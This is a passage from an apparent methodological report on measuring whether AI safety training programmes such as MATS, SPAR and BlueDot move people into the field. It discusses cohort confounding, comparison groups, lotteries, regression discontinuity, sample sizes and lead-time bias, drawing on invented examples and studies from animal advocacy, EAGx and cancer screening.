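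In the original example the course had no effect, whereas here it got much better every year. Mixtures of these two explanations fit equally well. If the calendar trend adds 1 point a year, the cohort and experience trends must add 3 points each. In general, adding any number *k* of points per calendar year and subtracting *k* from both the cohort trend and the experience trend leaves a model's predictions unchanged. Collecting more cohorts or following them for longer doesn't help, because the equation holds for every new observation too.

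Sudden changes are easier to detect than steady trends. Kairos's applicants mention events from 2026, which may also have pushed earlier participants to look for jobs. Kairos could check whether people who did SPAR in 2024 and 2025 also began entering the field faster in the second half of 2026. If they did, a new curriculum can't be the reason, because they never took it.

To separate steady trends, an organiser needs an assumption or information from outside the programme. The simplest assumption is that the cohorts are equally good. An organiser who assumed this in the invented example would correctly attribute the whole 4-point rise to calendar time. The assumption is reasonable for a course that kept the same syllabus, facilitators and admission standards, but few programmes stay the same for three years. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so even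 with identical teaching, the two cohorts would probably have had very different job prospects.

It isn't clear whether later MATS cohorts are better. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic says the median participant has been getting worse and that many now can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The MATS leader disagrees and says mentors' ratings, placements and scores on a coding test have all risen. They partly value different things, and the MATS leader accepts that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out research. If employers also want such people, choosing better programmers would raise the placement rate even if MATS taught them nothing.

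Organisers can also replace one of the three time measures with the factor it stands for. For students, maturation probably comes mainly from graduating, and two people in the same cohort can graduate years apart. If organisers record graduation dates, they can compare two 2023 participants in the same calendar year, for example one who graduated in 2024 and one who graduated in 2026. This works only to the extent that graduation is what matters. Similarly, an outside count of job openings can replace the calendar year.

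### Dividing by openings or by a benchmark

Suppose the invented job market has 100 suitable openings in year one, then 160, 240, 320 and 400 in the next four years. The first cohort's three years contain 500 openings and the third cohort's contain 960. Dividing entrants by openings gives 46 entrants per 1,000 openings for the first cohort and 43 for the third, so the third cohort no longer appears to have done better.

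It has even turned into a slight decline, because people who enter early are no longer available for later openings. Working year by year avoids this. In every year, people who haven't yet entered have a 5% chance of entering for each 100 openings.

Real openings are harder to count, so an organiser might divide by McAleese's head count instead. That measures the size of the field, but the number of openings depends mostly on how fast the field grows. A field of 1,000 people that loses 10% of its staff every year needs 270 new people to grow by 17% and 500 to grow by 40%. Both growth rates are within the range for 2022 to 2025, so the adjustment could be off by nearly a factor of two. If the field stopped growing, it would still have 1,000 people but only 100 openings a year.

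Many openings are also out of reach for someone who has just finished a course. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what employers needed. Its recommendations for training programmes include placing people directly in policy work and giving them access to production codebases, which suggests that candidates often lack practical experience. For a student course, counting a job board's junior vacancies would be better than counting all of them, as long as the board hasn't become more thorough.

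An organiser can get a benchmark entry rate without counting openings by measuring how the rate changes in a group that faces the same job market but didn't take the course, such as people who attended a general machine-learning summer school. If these people are a fifth as likely to enter the field every year as people on the invented course, 4.9% of those starting in year one enter within three years, compared with 9.3% of those starting in year three.

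| Invented groups | Starting in year 1 | Starting in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Course | 23.1% | 40.9% |
| Summer school | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| Course divided by summer school | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Course minus summer school | 18 points | 32 points |

Division makes the course look stable or slightly worse, while subtraction makes it look much better. Division is more accurate here because growth multiplied everyone's yearly chance by the same factor. Subtraction would be right if growth had added the same number of percentage points to everyone's chance, for instance if a new government institute had hired equally from both groups. An organiser should decide which kind of growth is more plausible before seeing the results, or publish both calculations.

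The benchmark also can't show that the course works. People who took the course were about five times as likely to enter the field as people from the summer school, even though the course had no effect, because the whole difference came from selection. To measure the course's effect, the organiser needs a comparison group of people who were similar to the participants at the start, followed over the same dates.

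A benchmark can fail even to correct for growth if the job market changes differently for different people. Kairos says its most promising participants are entering the field much faster than before, but ordinary participants may be finding it harder. If so, a benchmark made up mostly of typical candidates would show falling entry rates, and a programme for exceptional candidates would seem to be improving when only the job market for those candidates had improved.

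### When applicants multiply faster than jobs

Growth can also make a good programme look bad. If the number of job seekers grows as fast as applications to MATS (1.8-fold a year) and the number of jobs grows as fast as MATS's estimate of deployed researchers (1.25-fold a year), the number of jobs per job seeker falls by 31% a year.

Suppose a course's graduates have a 10% chance of entering the field in year one, and that this chance falls in line with jobs per applicant to 6.9%, 4.8%, 3.3% and 2.3% over the next four years. Then 20% of the people who start in year one enter within three years, but only 10% of those who start in year three do, although the course is just as good. An organiser who saw that result might replace a good curriculum, and a donor might stop funding the course.

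The real decline is probably less steep, because applications overstate the competition. One person can apply to several programmes, and Kairos says that many of SPAR's extra applications seem to be of lower quality. For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of everyone who began an application but about 7% of those who completed every stage, so around four in ten applicants didn't finish. Deployed researchers are also only part of the job market, which includes policy and operations.

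Funding is expected to triple in 2026, but applications to SPAR rose 150% in half a year, so nobody can yet say whether it is becoming easier or harder for a typical alumnus to find a job. Course organisers can collect some evidence by asking alumni how many relevant jobs they applied for and how many interviews they got. If alumni from every cohort report more applications per interview in the same year, the job market is the likely cause. Treating a place on a selective fellowship as a sign of progress needs the same care, because a place at MATS was much harder to get in 2025 than in 2022.

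### Jobs that alumni create

All these adjustments treat the growth of the field as external to programmes, but programmes cause some of it. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after taking part in MATS, and McAleese counts 19 people at Apollo. His list also includes 20 people at MATS itself and five in Harvard's student group. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and 12 by September, and hopes to have 18 by the end of the year.

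Dividing by openings can remove part of a programme's real effect, because the programme may itself create openings. Suppose that without a certain fellowship there would be 300 openings a year, and 20 of the people who now take part would get one. With the fellowship, its alumni start organisations that create another 60 openings, and 24 participants get jobs. In both cases about 67 participants get jobs per 1,000 openings, so the adjusted figure shows no effect, even though there are 60 more jobs and four more participants have one.

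This hardly matters for a single reading group, whose alumni create a tiny share of the field's jobs, but it matters a great deal for MATS, or for a funder judging all its training grants together. They could report the adjusted entry rate alongside a separate count of jobs at organisations founded by alumni. If they left those jobs out of the openings, they would also have to leave out the founders and the participants who took the jobs.

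Some of the jobs founders created might have existed anyway. If money is scarce, a grant to a new organisation may come at the expense of an older one that would have hired just as many people. That seems less likely in 2026, because Coefficient Giving is looking for founders through Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 to over $200 million, according to Manifund. But the critic in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that people who only want the field to grow could join a large existing organisation, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can already absorb a lot of talent. If so, some of the 19 people at Apollo would have found safety jobs elsewhere, and crediting MATS with all 19 would overstate its effect.

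## Following a comparison group over the same period

A comparison group is a set of similar people who did not take the programme, followed from the same date for the same length of time. They face the same job market as the participants and have as long to finish their degrees. Growth in the field raises the rate at which both groups enter it, so subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes that effect.

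In the last section's invented job market, 23% of people who start in year one enter within three years, and 41% of people who start in year three do. Suppose a course that has no effect admits 100 people in year one and turns away 100 similar ones. About 23 from each group will enter, so the difference is zero. If the course admits and rejects the same numbers in year three, about 41 from each group will enter, and the difference is again zero. But an organiser who compares the people admitted in year three with the people rejected in year one will find a difference of 18 percentage points and wrongly credit it to the course.

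Even if a course stays equally effective, the gap between its participants and the comparison group can depend on the job market. A course that raises everyone's yearly chance of entry by a quarter would increase three-year entry from 23% to 28% for people starting in year one, and from 41% to 49% for people starting in year three. The gap would grow from five percentage points to eight. A comparison group rules out growth as the explanation for a gap, but a gap measured in 2024 may be a different size in 2027.

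### What 17 programmes have published

The 2026 audit of AI safety talent programmes looked for comparison groups at 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, and found none. The programmes had also not published any follow-up of their rejected applicants. The auditor, who is new to AI safety, used AI for the first search, then checked every figure against the programmes' own pages.

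Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them did so by asking their participants. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents (not to be confused with the 78% working on alignment) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The audit criticises MATS for combining the two answers, which makes the figure hard to interpret. It also notes that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suggests that people this motivated might have found another way in. That is possible, but willingness to work unpaid doesn't show that another route was open to them.

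The audit covers only what programmes have published. MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, replied that Coefficient Giving had internally investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and never shared the investigations. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them used a comparison group.

According to the audit, all 17 programs could already form a comparison group, because each rejects most of its applicants, scores them numerically and has their contact details. The claim about rejections is too broad, at least for the past, because BlueDot accepted most applicants to its 2022 course. Still, BlueDot turned down 108 people, and it could look them up today the same way it looked up the 342. ML4Good says it will try to follow a comparison group for its next cohort.

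### Drawing lots

The most reliable design is a lottery. Admissions staff accept the clearly suitable applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones, and draw lots among the rest, say 40 people for the last 20 places. They then follow all 40 from the date of the draw, which is time zero. Chance alone decides which of them get in, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways that application forms don't record, such as determination.

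Kidd's main objection is that MATS fellows are chosen by mentors, who are volunteers and want to work with the best people available. He also thinks that AGI may be only a few years away, so a cohort of slightly weaker fellows would be a real loss. Others in the discussion thought it unfair that a top applicant could miss out by chance. One reply was that rankings among good applicants are mostly noise, and that a programme could announce the rules in advance and give those who missed out a certificate showing that they had qualified.

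A lottery can respect mentors' preferences if it takes place only when a mentor has two finalists and no preference between them. Tossing a coin then sacrifices very little. But if 30 of MATS's roughly 100 mentors agreed to this in each round, MATS would need about ten rounds to get the 290 people per group needed according to a later calculation.

A lottery's main weakness is that the losers have less reason to answer follow-up emails, and some may be so discouraged that they give up on the field. If they do, the comparison group does worse than it would have if the programme had never existed, which makes the programme look more effective than it is.

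### Two trials in animal advocacy

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving the lives of animals, has run two lotteries of this kind. One tested an online course of about nine weeks, and the other tested a one-hour careers call. The charity publicly registered both plans in advance. It invited a random half of applicants and sent the rest an apology saying it couldn't offer them the service.

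| | Online course | Careers call |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 321 | 134 |
| Invited | 161 | 68 |
| Took part | 120 did at least a tenth of the course | 62 had a call |
| Completed the course | 42 | – |

A survey six months after people applied covered their attitudes, career plans, career-related behaviour and expected impact. People invited to the course reported more changes to their career plans than the control group did. The share who said they had found a new role that could help them do good for animals was about 10 percentage points higher among people invited to a call than in the control group. Neither the course nor the call seemed to change attitudes.

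The charity called this tentative evidence of positive effects, which may overstate it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. More people also dropped out of the control groups than out of the invited groups. A commenter who had discussed the study with the charity thought the uneven dropout meant nobody could be confident that the services had any effect.

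Random assignment doesn't protect against this kind of loss. Suppose the course has no effect, and 16 people in each group of 160 find a new job. All 16 in the invited group answer the survey, along with 84 others, but only eight of the 16 in the control group do, along with 72 others. Among those who answer, 16% of the invited group will have found a new job, compared with 10% of the control group.

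The charity therefore also compared people's LinkedIn profiles when they applied with their profiles in late July or early August 2021, 7.5 to 13 months later. This comparison didn't depend on anyone replying. The charity described the results as promising for both services. The range in follow-up times matters much less here than it would in a comparison of cohorts, because the lottery gave both groups a similar mix of early and late applicants. The bigger limitation is that 13 months is short for a career change, and the charity thought most people had not yet had time to act on new plans.

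When it advertised its 2022 course, Animal Advocacy Careers wrote that about 7% of participants in the first three cohorts had started a new paid role in effective animal advocacy within six months of signing up. It acknowledged that some would have done so anyway, but said its study suggested that the course makes people more likely to start a relevant job. That claim is more confident than the original write-up. In a later count of placements, Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) says that the number does not account for what would have happened without the course. To adjust for this, the charity interviewed participants who had found jobs, so it again relied on self-reports.

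The experiment also required the charity to turn away half its applicants, which it gives as one reason why it had served so few people. MATS wouldn't have this problem, because it already rejects over 90% of applicants and could draw lots for a few places without admitting fewer people.

### Just above and just below the bar

Programmes that won't admit applicants by lottery can use the admission scores they already have. In a *regression discontinuity* design, an evaluator compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The evaluator retrieves the scores and decisions from a past round, looks up what everyone near the cutoff is doing now, and checks whether the entry rate jumps at the cutoff. Time zero is the decision date, which is the same for both groups.

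In this invented round, the cutoff is 70 and each band contains the same number of people.

| Score | Decision | Entered within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | Rejected | 12% |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 16% |
| 70–74 | Admitted | 28% |
| 75–79 | Admitted | 32% |

The entry rate rises by four percentage points from one band to the next on each side of the cutoff, because stronger applicants are more likely to enter whether or not they are admitted. If the programme had no effect, the rate in the 70–74 band would be about 20%. It is 28%, so the programme's effect is eight points. Comparing everyone admitted (30%) with everyone rejected (14%) would give 16 points, twice the true effect.

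The audit recommends this design, with full-time AI safety work at 18 months as the main outcome and publications as a second. Both can usually be found online, so the study wouldn't need a survey or disrupt any cohort.

The audit argues that applicants near the cutoff are almost interchangeable. It cites a senior researcher who compared his early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average change was only 0.05 points, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.37. He had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average". These are one person's impressions rather than admission scores, so they are only indirect evidence about any programme's cutoff. The design can still work if scores near the cutoff are meaningful, because it can allow for a steady relationship between scores and outcomes,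 as in the example, as long as nothing else changes abruptly at 70.

A reviewer who badly wants an applicant may raise a 68 to a 71, and the people just above the cutoff will then include reviewers' favourites. Unusually many 70s and 71s and a shortage of 68s and 69s would be a warning sign. Another commenter, who had hired technical staff in industry, said that panel members often use the same label for different criteria, and that standards drift as the panel's membership changes. An evaluator should therefore compare applicants within a round and, if two people scored the same application, check how far apart their scores are.

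Someone who works with ML4Good objected that cutoffs aren't always arbitrary. ML4Good may run a course for 15 people because only 15 of 100 applicants meet its standard, and it would have taken 25 if 25 had been good enough. But a fixed standard works as well for this design as a fixed number of places, provided that staff apply it to the score and don't make exceptions. The same person expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

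Comparison is harder when each mentor picks from a shortlist, because no single score decides who gets in. A programme could instead use the pass mark from an earlier stage, such as a coding test, but many people who pass the test will still be rejected later. If one in ten of those who narrowly pass get a place, a programme that raises its fellows' entry rate by 20 percentage points will produce a jump of only two points at the pass mark. A simpler alternative is to ask mentors whom they would have taken next, then follow both the chosen fellow and the runner-up. No mentor has to accept a fellow they didn't want, but mentors probably had some reason for preferring the person they chose.

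### Staggered start dates

If a course can eventually take everyone who qualifies, the organiser can randomise when people start. Suppose 200 qualified people apply in January, and the organiser draws lots to decide which 100 start in February and which 100 start in August. Time zero for both groups is the January draw. Until August, the second group is a good comparison group. After that, both groups have taken the course, and the difference between them shows only the effect of taking it six months earlier.

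The main problem is that the comparison ends too soon. With the invented lags used throughout this report, 6% of an introductory course's participants enter within a year, so there might be three entrants per 100 by August. The design suits outcomes that appear within weeks, such as whether someone applies for a research programme. People on the waiting list may also put off other plans because they have been promised a place, which would make the course look more effective than it is.

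If staggered starts weren't planned, the autumn cohort is a poor comparison group for the spring one, because someone who found an AI safety job in June is unlikely to sign up for an introductory course in August. Suppose 5% of interested people find a job between February and August whether or not they take a course. By August, about 5% of the spring cohort will have found jobs, compared with almost none of the autumn cohort, even if the course is useless. The comparison group has to come from a list that existed in February.

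### Matched non-participants and the EAGx study

The weakest of the four designs compares participants with people who never applied or turned down a place. For each participant, the evaluator looks for someone with similar education, experience and interest in AI safety, and follows both from the date the participant was admitted.

Evaluators often combine this with *difference-in-differences*. They measure both groups before and after the programme, and subtract the comparison group's change from the participants' change:

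(participants after − participants before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

Subtracting the comparison group's change from the participants' change removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change they share. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the programme both groups would have changed by the same amount. The first measurement doesn't help when the outcome is entry into the field, because nobody in either group has entered yet and the calculation reduces to the later difference in entry rates. The estimate then depends entirely on how well the groups are matched, and two people with the same degree and CV can differ greatly in how much they want to change careers.

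James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024) used difference-in-differences to study EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference they had helped to organise. They invited about 300 successful applicants to fill in a survey before the conference in September 2023. Their comparison group was people from the conference mailing list, Facebook groups and personal contacts who didn't attend. This group answered the survey in October and November. Both groups got the same questions again about six months later, between March and May 2024.

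The survey asked how many effective altruism events people had attended, how many friends they had in the movement, how much they had donated, how they ranked causes, and when they had last, for example, volunteered or applied for a job at a related organisation. It did not ask whether the conference had been useful. Fodor and Tidmarsh sent two reminders and then a personal message, and offered a sticker and a donation of A$50 to a charity of the respondent's choice. Even so, about 42% of each group dropped out, leaving 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees. The evaluation cost roughly A$10,000, including labour.

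Of the 20 numerical measures, 19 showed no significant difference between the groups' changes. The exception was donations. Attendees' donations rose by A$43 on average and non-attendees' fell by A$1,263, a difference of A$1,306 (p = 0.004). Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe the conference caused this. The Australian tax year ends in June, so people who give once a year had a donation to report in the first survey and none in the second. When the researchers removed the donors they suspected of following this pattern, the difference fell to A$341 and was no longer significant. Both groups were surveyed over the same period, but more of the annual donors were in the comparison group, so the effect of the tax year did not cancel out.

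The groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for non-attendees, and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9. They had also applied for jobs at effective altruism organisations much more recently. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that the attendees were younger and included more students, but they hadn't asked about age. One commenter doubted that such different groups would have followed parallel trends. Another replied that the comparison could hide a large benefit only if, without the conference, attendees would have become much less engaged while non-attendees stayed the same, which seems unlikely.

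The second commenter is probably right about large average effects on engagement. The study provides much less evidence about careers, because only about 15% of attendees completed both surveys and six months is a short time to change jobs. A member of the team that supports these conferences said they mainly aim for concrete changes of plan, and that much of the value may come from a few cases. The survey also didn't ask whether attendees had been to such a conference before. Several commenters thought their first one had mattered most, so a study that mixes newcomers and regulars is weak evidence about early exposure.

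### Who counts as having taken the course

In all these designs, people have to stay in the group they were in at time zero. Animal Advocacy Careers did this properly by including everyone it had invited and had data for in its main comparison, although only 42 of the 161 people invited to the online course finished it.

Suppose an organiser invites 160 people to a course that has no effect on whether they change careers, and follows another 160 as a control group. In each group, 40 people are the sort who finish what they start, and 12 of them (30%) change careers. Of the other 120, 12 (10%) do. Both groups therefore have a rate of 15%. But if the organiser counts only finishers as having taken the course, the comparison becomes 30% against 15%. Moving the 120 dropouts into the comparison group widens this false difference to 30% against 13%.

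With longer programmes, counting only finishers can also cause an error in the opposite direction. If someone leaves a six-month programme after three months to take a job, that early success counts against the programme because they didn't finish. The finishers could hardly have taken a job during those six months, which also makes the programme look worse. Epidemiologists call such a period *immortal time*, because in drug studies a patient has to survive until the prescription to count as treated. There it makes the drug look better, since the outcome being measured is death.

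An organiser can estimate the effect on people who took part while keeping the comparison groups intact. About 75% of the people invited to the animal advocacy course did at least a tenth of it. If an invitation raised entry by six percentage points and had no effect on people who did less than a tenth, the effect on the rest would be six divided by 0.75, or eight points.

### Reading groups that admit everyone

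Many student reading groups accept anyone who signs up, so they have no rejected applicants to use as a comparison group and no admission scores. It is also hard to tell when a student's exposure began. A student may have heard a talk in September, joined a mailing list in October and started reading in February. Friends who never signed up may have read the same essays.

Everyone who signs up at a student societies fair can be followed from the same date. Without turning anyone away, the organiser could send a personal invitation to a random half of the names and the usual mass email to the rest, then follow the whole list. However, most people will ignore whichever message they get. If 20% of the first half and 5% of the second half join a reading group that raises its members' entry rate by ten points, the first half's overall rate will be only 1.5 points higher than the second's. Detecting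 an increase from 3% to 4.5% takes about 2,500 people in each half, which is more than one university group is likely to have.

Several groups could pool their lists, or compare students who signed up and attended with those who signed up but had a timetable clash. Clashes are not quite random, since a physics student with Wednesday labs differs from a philosophy student without them, but this comparison is better than comparing members with people who lost interest. The hundred or so people who applied to the Harvard and MIT programme but never enrolled could also serve as a comparison group, if the organisers know why each of them didn't enrol.

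### When rejected applicants go elsewhere

A comparison group doesn't stay untreated for long, because people who narrowly miss a place at one programme apply to others or to the same one again. They have plenty of choice. The audit cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026.

Suppose a fellowship raises anyone's chance of entering the field within three years by 20 percentage points. Of 100 fellows, 40 enter, and only 20 would have done so without any programme. The comparison group is 100 similar applicants the fellowship rejected. Half of them join an equally good programme elsewhere, and 22 of those 50 enter. Of the 50 who join nothing, 8 enter. In total, 30 of the comparison group enter, so the measured difference is 10 points, half the fellowship's effect compared with no programme.

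The difference between accepted and rejected applicants shrinks as the follow-up period gets longer. Six months after the decision, few rejected applicants have finished another programme, but few people in either group have jobs yet. By three years, many rejected applicants have finished another programme. The difference can also close because rejected applicants find jobs later on their own, which the next section discusses.

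It is better to keep everyone in the comparison group, record which other programmes they joined, and state which question the comparison answers. In the example, dropping those who joined another programme leaves 50 people with an entry rate of 16% and raises the difference to 24 points. This is too high, because the keenest people were the ones who found another programme. The 10-point difference is the benefit of this fellowship when many others are available, which is what its own donors need to know. A funder thinking of closing every fellowship at once would need the 20-point figure instead.

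Participants can also take jobs that the comparison group would have got. Suppose 50 admitted and 50 rejected applicants compete for the same 20 jobs, and each group would get ten without the programme. If the admitted group instead gets 14 and the rejected group six, the difference is 16 percentage points, but the field has the same number of people. The audit raises this problem and notes that none of the 17 programmes has published anything on it. It suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, which other finalists they had and how they would have filled the job without this person. Employers still benefit from a good match, and one commenter pointed out that programmes save them time by screening candidates.

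### How many people it takes

Most AI safety programmes are too small to measure their effect alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between entry rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Entry rate without the programme | Entry rate with it | People needed in each group |
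|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,860 |

The last row is closer to an introductory course, where few people enter the field within the first year or two. These numbers count only people whose outcomes the evaluator knows, so with the EAGx study's dropout rate of 42%, the required 290 people becomes 500. A regression discontinuity often needs around three times as many people as a lottery, because it has to separate the jump at the cutoff from the slope.

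According to the audit, LASR Labs, a research programme, takes 12 to 16 fellows a round, and ARENA, a technical training course, takes 30. Even with 60 people in each group, a study has about a 25% chance of detecting a rise in the entry rate from 20% to 30%. Its estimate would have to be at least 15 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate the true ten-point rise by half or more. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest that larger conferences could draw lots among about 60 borderline applicants, with 30 in each group. A study of that size would detect the same rise about one time in seven.

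The EAGx study was also too small. A commenter estimated that, with 38 and 40 people in its two groups, it had a 22.8% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on its attitude and behaviour scales, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. A non-significant result from such a small study doesn't show that a programme failed. Reporting the confidence interval makes this clear. For example, an estimate of ten points with an interval from −5 to 25 is consistent with both failure and great success.

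The audit's solution is to pool results from several programmes, which would have to agree on the window, time zero and the definition of entry. The pooled result would be an average, so one programme's good results could obscure another's bad ones.

### The few people who matter most

The person from ML4Good thinks the best three participants in a cohort often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing applicants near the admission cutoff leaves out people like those three, and so does a lottery for the last few places.

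The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme, so its effect may be largest near the cutoff. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and MATS has at least one apparent counterexample. Marius Hobbhahn, who was not a borderline applicant, has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. His statement is also a self-report, though a founder is well placed to know how the organisation started.

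The auditor accepts that the estimate is local. It can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but it isn't enough to decide whether the programme should exist. Counting organisations founded or major papers written would measure more directly what ML4Good cares about, but these are so rare that no realistic comparison group would have enough of them. For the top few participants, the best evidence is probably detailed case histories that include what employers and co-founders remember.

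### Registering the analysis beforehand

A retrospective study is easy to run because the results already exist, but this also makes it easy to bias. One commenter pointed out that MATS could already run the audit's design on its own applicant data and publish the result only if it was favourable. An evaluator who can choose between 12 and 18 months of follow-up, and decide afterwards whether a PhD counts as entry, also has four results to choose from.

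The auditor recommends publishing the outcome definitions and the analysis plan, with a timestamp, before anyone sees the data. Whoever decides whether a job counts as AI safety work should not know which applicants were admitted. A LinkedIn profile that shows someone's job will often list the fellowship too, so another person would have to remove mentions of the fellowship first.

Registration can't prove that nobody looked at the results beforehand. MATS staff already know where many of their alumni work, though they probably know much less about the people they rejected. A programme could remove most of the remaining doubt by giving an outsider the full list of scores and decisions, and agreeing in advance that the outsider will publish whatever they find.

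## Earlier entry and additional entry

Some rejected applicants find AI safety jobs on their own a year or two later, so the gap between them and the people a programme admitted can shrink. How much it shrinks depends on how much of the programme's effect is *earlier entry*, which would have happened later anyway, and how much is *additional entry*, which would not have happened without the programme. Evaluators cannot tell the two apart after one year, because without the programme, someone who would have entered in year three and someone who would never have entered would both still be outside the field.

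### A gap that closes

An invented course admits 100 people, and the organiser follows them and a comparison group of 100 similar people from the same date.

| Years since admission | Entered, with the course | Entered, without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 3 | 35% | 31% | 4 points |
| 4 | 36% | 35% | 1 point |

An evaluator who stops after one year will report that the course added 12 people to the field, but one who follows up for four years will report that it added one. If the course costs £1,000 a place, each extra entrant seems to cost about £8,300 at one year and £100,000 at four.

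Both reports leave out the time people gained. If everyone enters halfway through a year and stays in the field, the gaps of 12, 10, 4 and 1 points each last a year. They add up to 27 person-years of AI safety work per 100 participants, at about £3,700 per person-year.

Those 27 person-years are the area between the curves on a chart of the two entry rates over time. Statisticians usually calculate it by comparing *restricted mean* times to entry. A restricted mean is the average time people spend outside the field before a chosen cutoff, and anyone who hasn't entered by then counts for the whole period. An ordinary mean wouldn't work, because most of these people may never enter. With a four-year cutoff, the restricted mean is 2.97 years with the course and 3.24 without it, so the course reduced the average time outside the field by 0.27 years, or just over three months, per person admitted.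 An organiser whose cohorts have different ages can calculate each mean from a Kaplan–Meier curve, as long as the oldest cohort has reached the cutoff.

The organiser should report both that 36% had entered after four years, compared with 35% without the course, and that participants had gained about 27 person-years per 100 people over that time. Repeating the calculation later also helps, because earlier entry adds a fixed number of person-years, whereas an additional entrant who stays adds another person-year every year.

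The curves can't show which individuals the course helped. The one-point gap at four years could be one additional entrant, or someone who would have entered in year five without the course. It could also be 11 additional entrants offset by ten people whom the course discouraged from entering the field.

### The same problem in cancer screening

Screening finds some cancers before they cause symptoms, and doctors call the time gained *lead time*. It also finds cancers that nobody would otherwise have diagnosed in the patient's lifetime, which is called *overdiagnosis*. At first, both look like an increase in cancer cases. Mistaking the early cases for extra ones is a form of lead-time bias.

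In *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, Duffy and Parmar (2013) modelled women aged 50 to 79 who were screened every two years until age 70. They built the model so that screening could only bring diagnoses forward, by about 40 months on average. Even so, the screened population had 62% more diagnoses than an unscreened one after five years, and 14% more after 20. The excess did not fall to 1% until year 30, a decade after screening stopped.

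The excess lasted so long partly because every round of screening diagnosed more cases early. A course that runs every year could inflate a head count of the field in the same way, which is a good reason to follow each cohort separately. Duffy and Parmar also calculated that lead time alone could produce an excess of 19% after ten years of Norway's screening programme. Other researchers had found an excess of 18% in that programme, so early diagnosis might explain all of it.

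A British trial invited about 196,000 men to a single blood test for prostate cancer between 2001 and 2007, and used about 219,000 others as a control group. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) compared the excess diagnoses in the invited group with the number of cancers the test had found. The excess was about 80% of that number after five years, 40% after ten and 12% after 15. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure included zero, and the excess may still be shrinking.

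The overdiagnosis estimate for lung cancer screening in a large American trial changed in the same way. *Effects of low-dose computed tomography on lung cancer screening* puts it at 18.5%, but *Considering lead-time bias in evaluating the effectiveness of lung cancer screening* reports that it fell to 3% when follow-up reached 11.3 years.

The same bias makes screening look worse, because overdiagnosis harms patients, but makes an AI safety course look better, because its funder hopes for additional entrants.

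### A gap that opens late

A short follow-up period can also hide a real effect. Suppose a second course persuades students to take a relevant master's degree before they look for work. Its entry rates after one, two, three and four years are 8%, 20%, 36% and 45%, while the comparison group's are 8%, 20%, 31% and 35%, as before. The gap is zero for the first two years, then five points, then ten. A donor who looked at 12-month results would probably stop funding the course.

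An organiser could also wrongly conclude that this course slows people down. Among those who enter within four years, the average lag is 2.1 years with the course and 1.8 without it. This can happen without the course delaying anyone, because the extra entrants arrive late and raise the average. The restricted mean avoids this problem because it includes people who never enter, and correctly shows a small gain of 0.1 years per person admitted.

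Evaluations of job training for unemployed people provide evidence of late effects. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) reviews 207 studies of government employment programmes, all of which used a comparison group or a statistical correction for selection. It groups the estimated effects by how long after the programme they were measured. The table gives the average increase in the employment rate, in percentage points.

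| Time since the programme ended | All programmes | Training | Job search assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 2 years | 5.4 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| More than 2 years | 8.7 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Card and colleagues attribute the small early effects of training partly to *lock-in*, in which people stop looking for jobs while they train and then need time to catch up with those who kept looking. Job search assistance pushes people to find work quickly without teaching them much, so its effect is less likely to grow.

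Different studies contribute to each row, so some of the change could come from comparing different programmes. Card and colleagues checked this by following the same programmes over time. Effects still rose between the first year and the second, mainly because of training, but on average they did not change after that. For subsidised private-sector jobs, the apparent rise was much larger, from 1.1 to 21.1 points, and it disappeared in the same check. The decline for job search assistance is also weak evidence, because the last figure in that column averages only seven estimates.

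A research fellowship resembles training, and a one-hour careers call resembles job search assistance. If the pattern carries over, the call will look better than the fellowship when the two are compared after six months. Lock-in may look even worse for a fellowship if follow-up starts at admission, since rejected applicants can go to interviews while the fellows are busy with research. But the people in these studies were mostly looking for any job, and AI safety is a small field that many participants will never enter, so the studies can't be used to estimate how large the effects would be for AI safety programmes.

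Studies that measured the time to a first job tended to find better short-term results than studies that measured employment. One possible reason is that someone who finds a job in month two and loses it in month five still counts as a quick success. An organiser who wants to measure speed should therefore also report how many people are working in the field on a fixed date.

### What MATS and BlueDot claim

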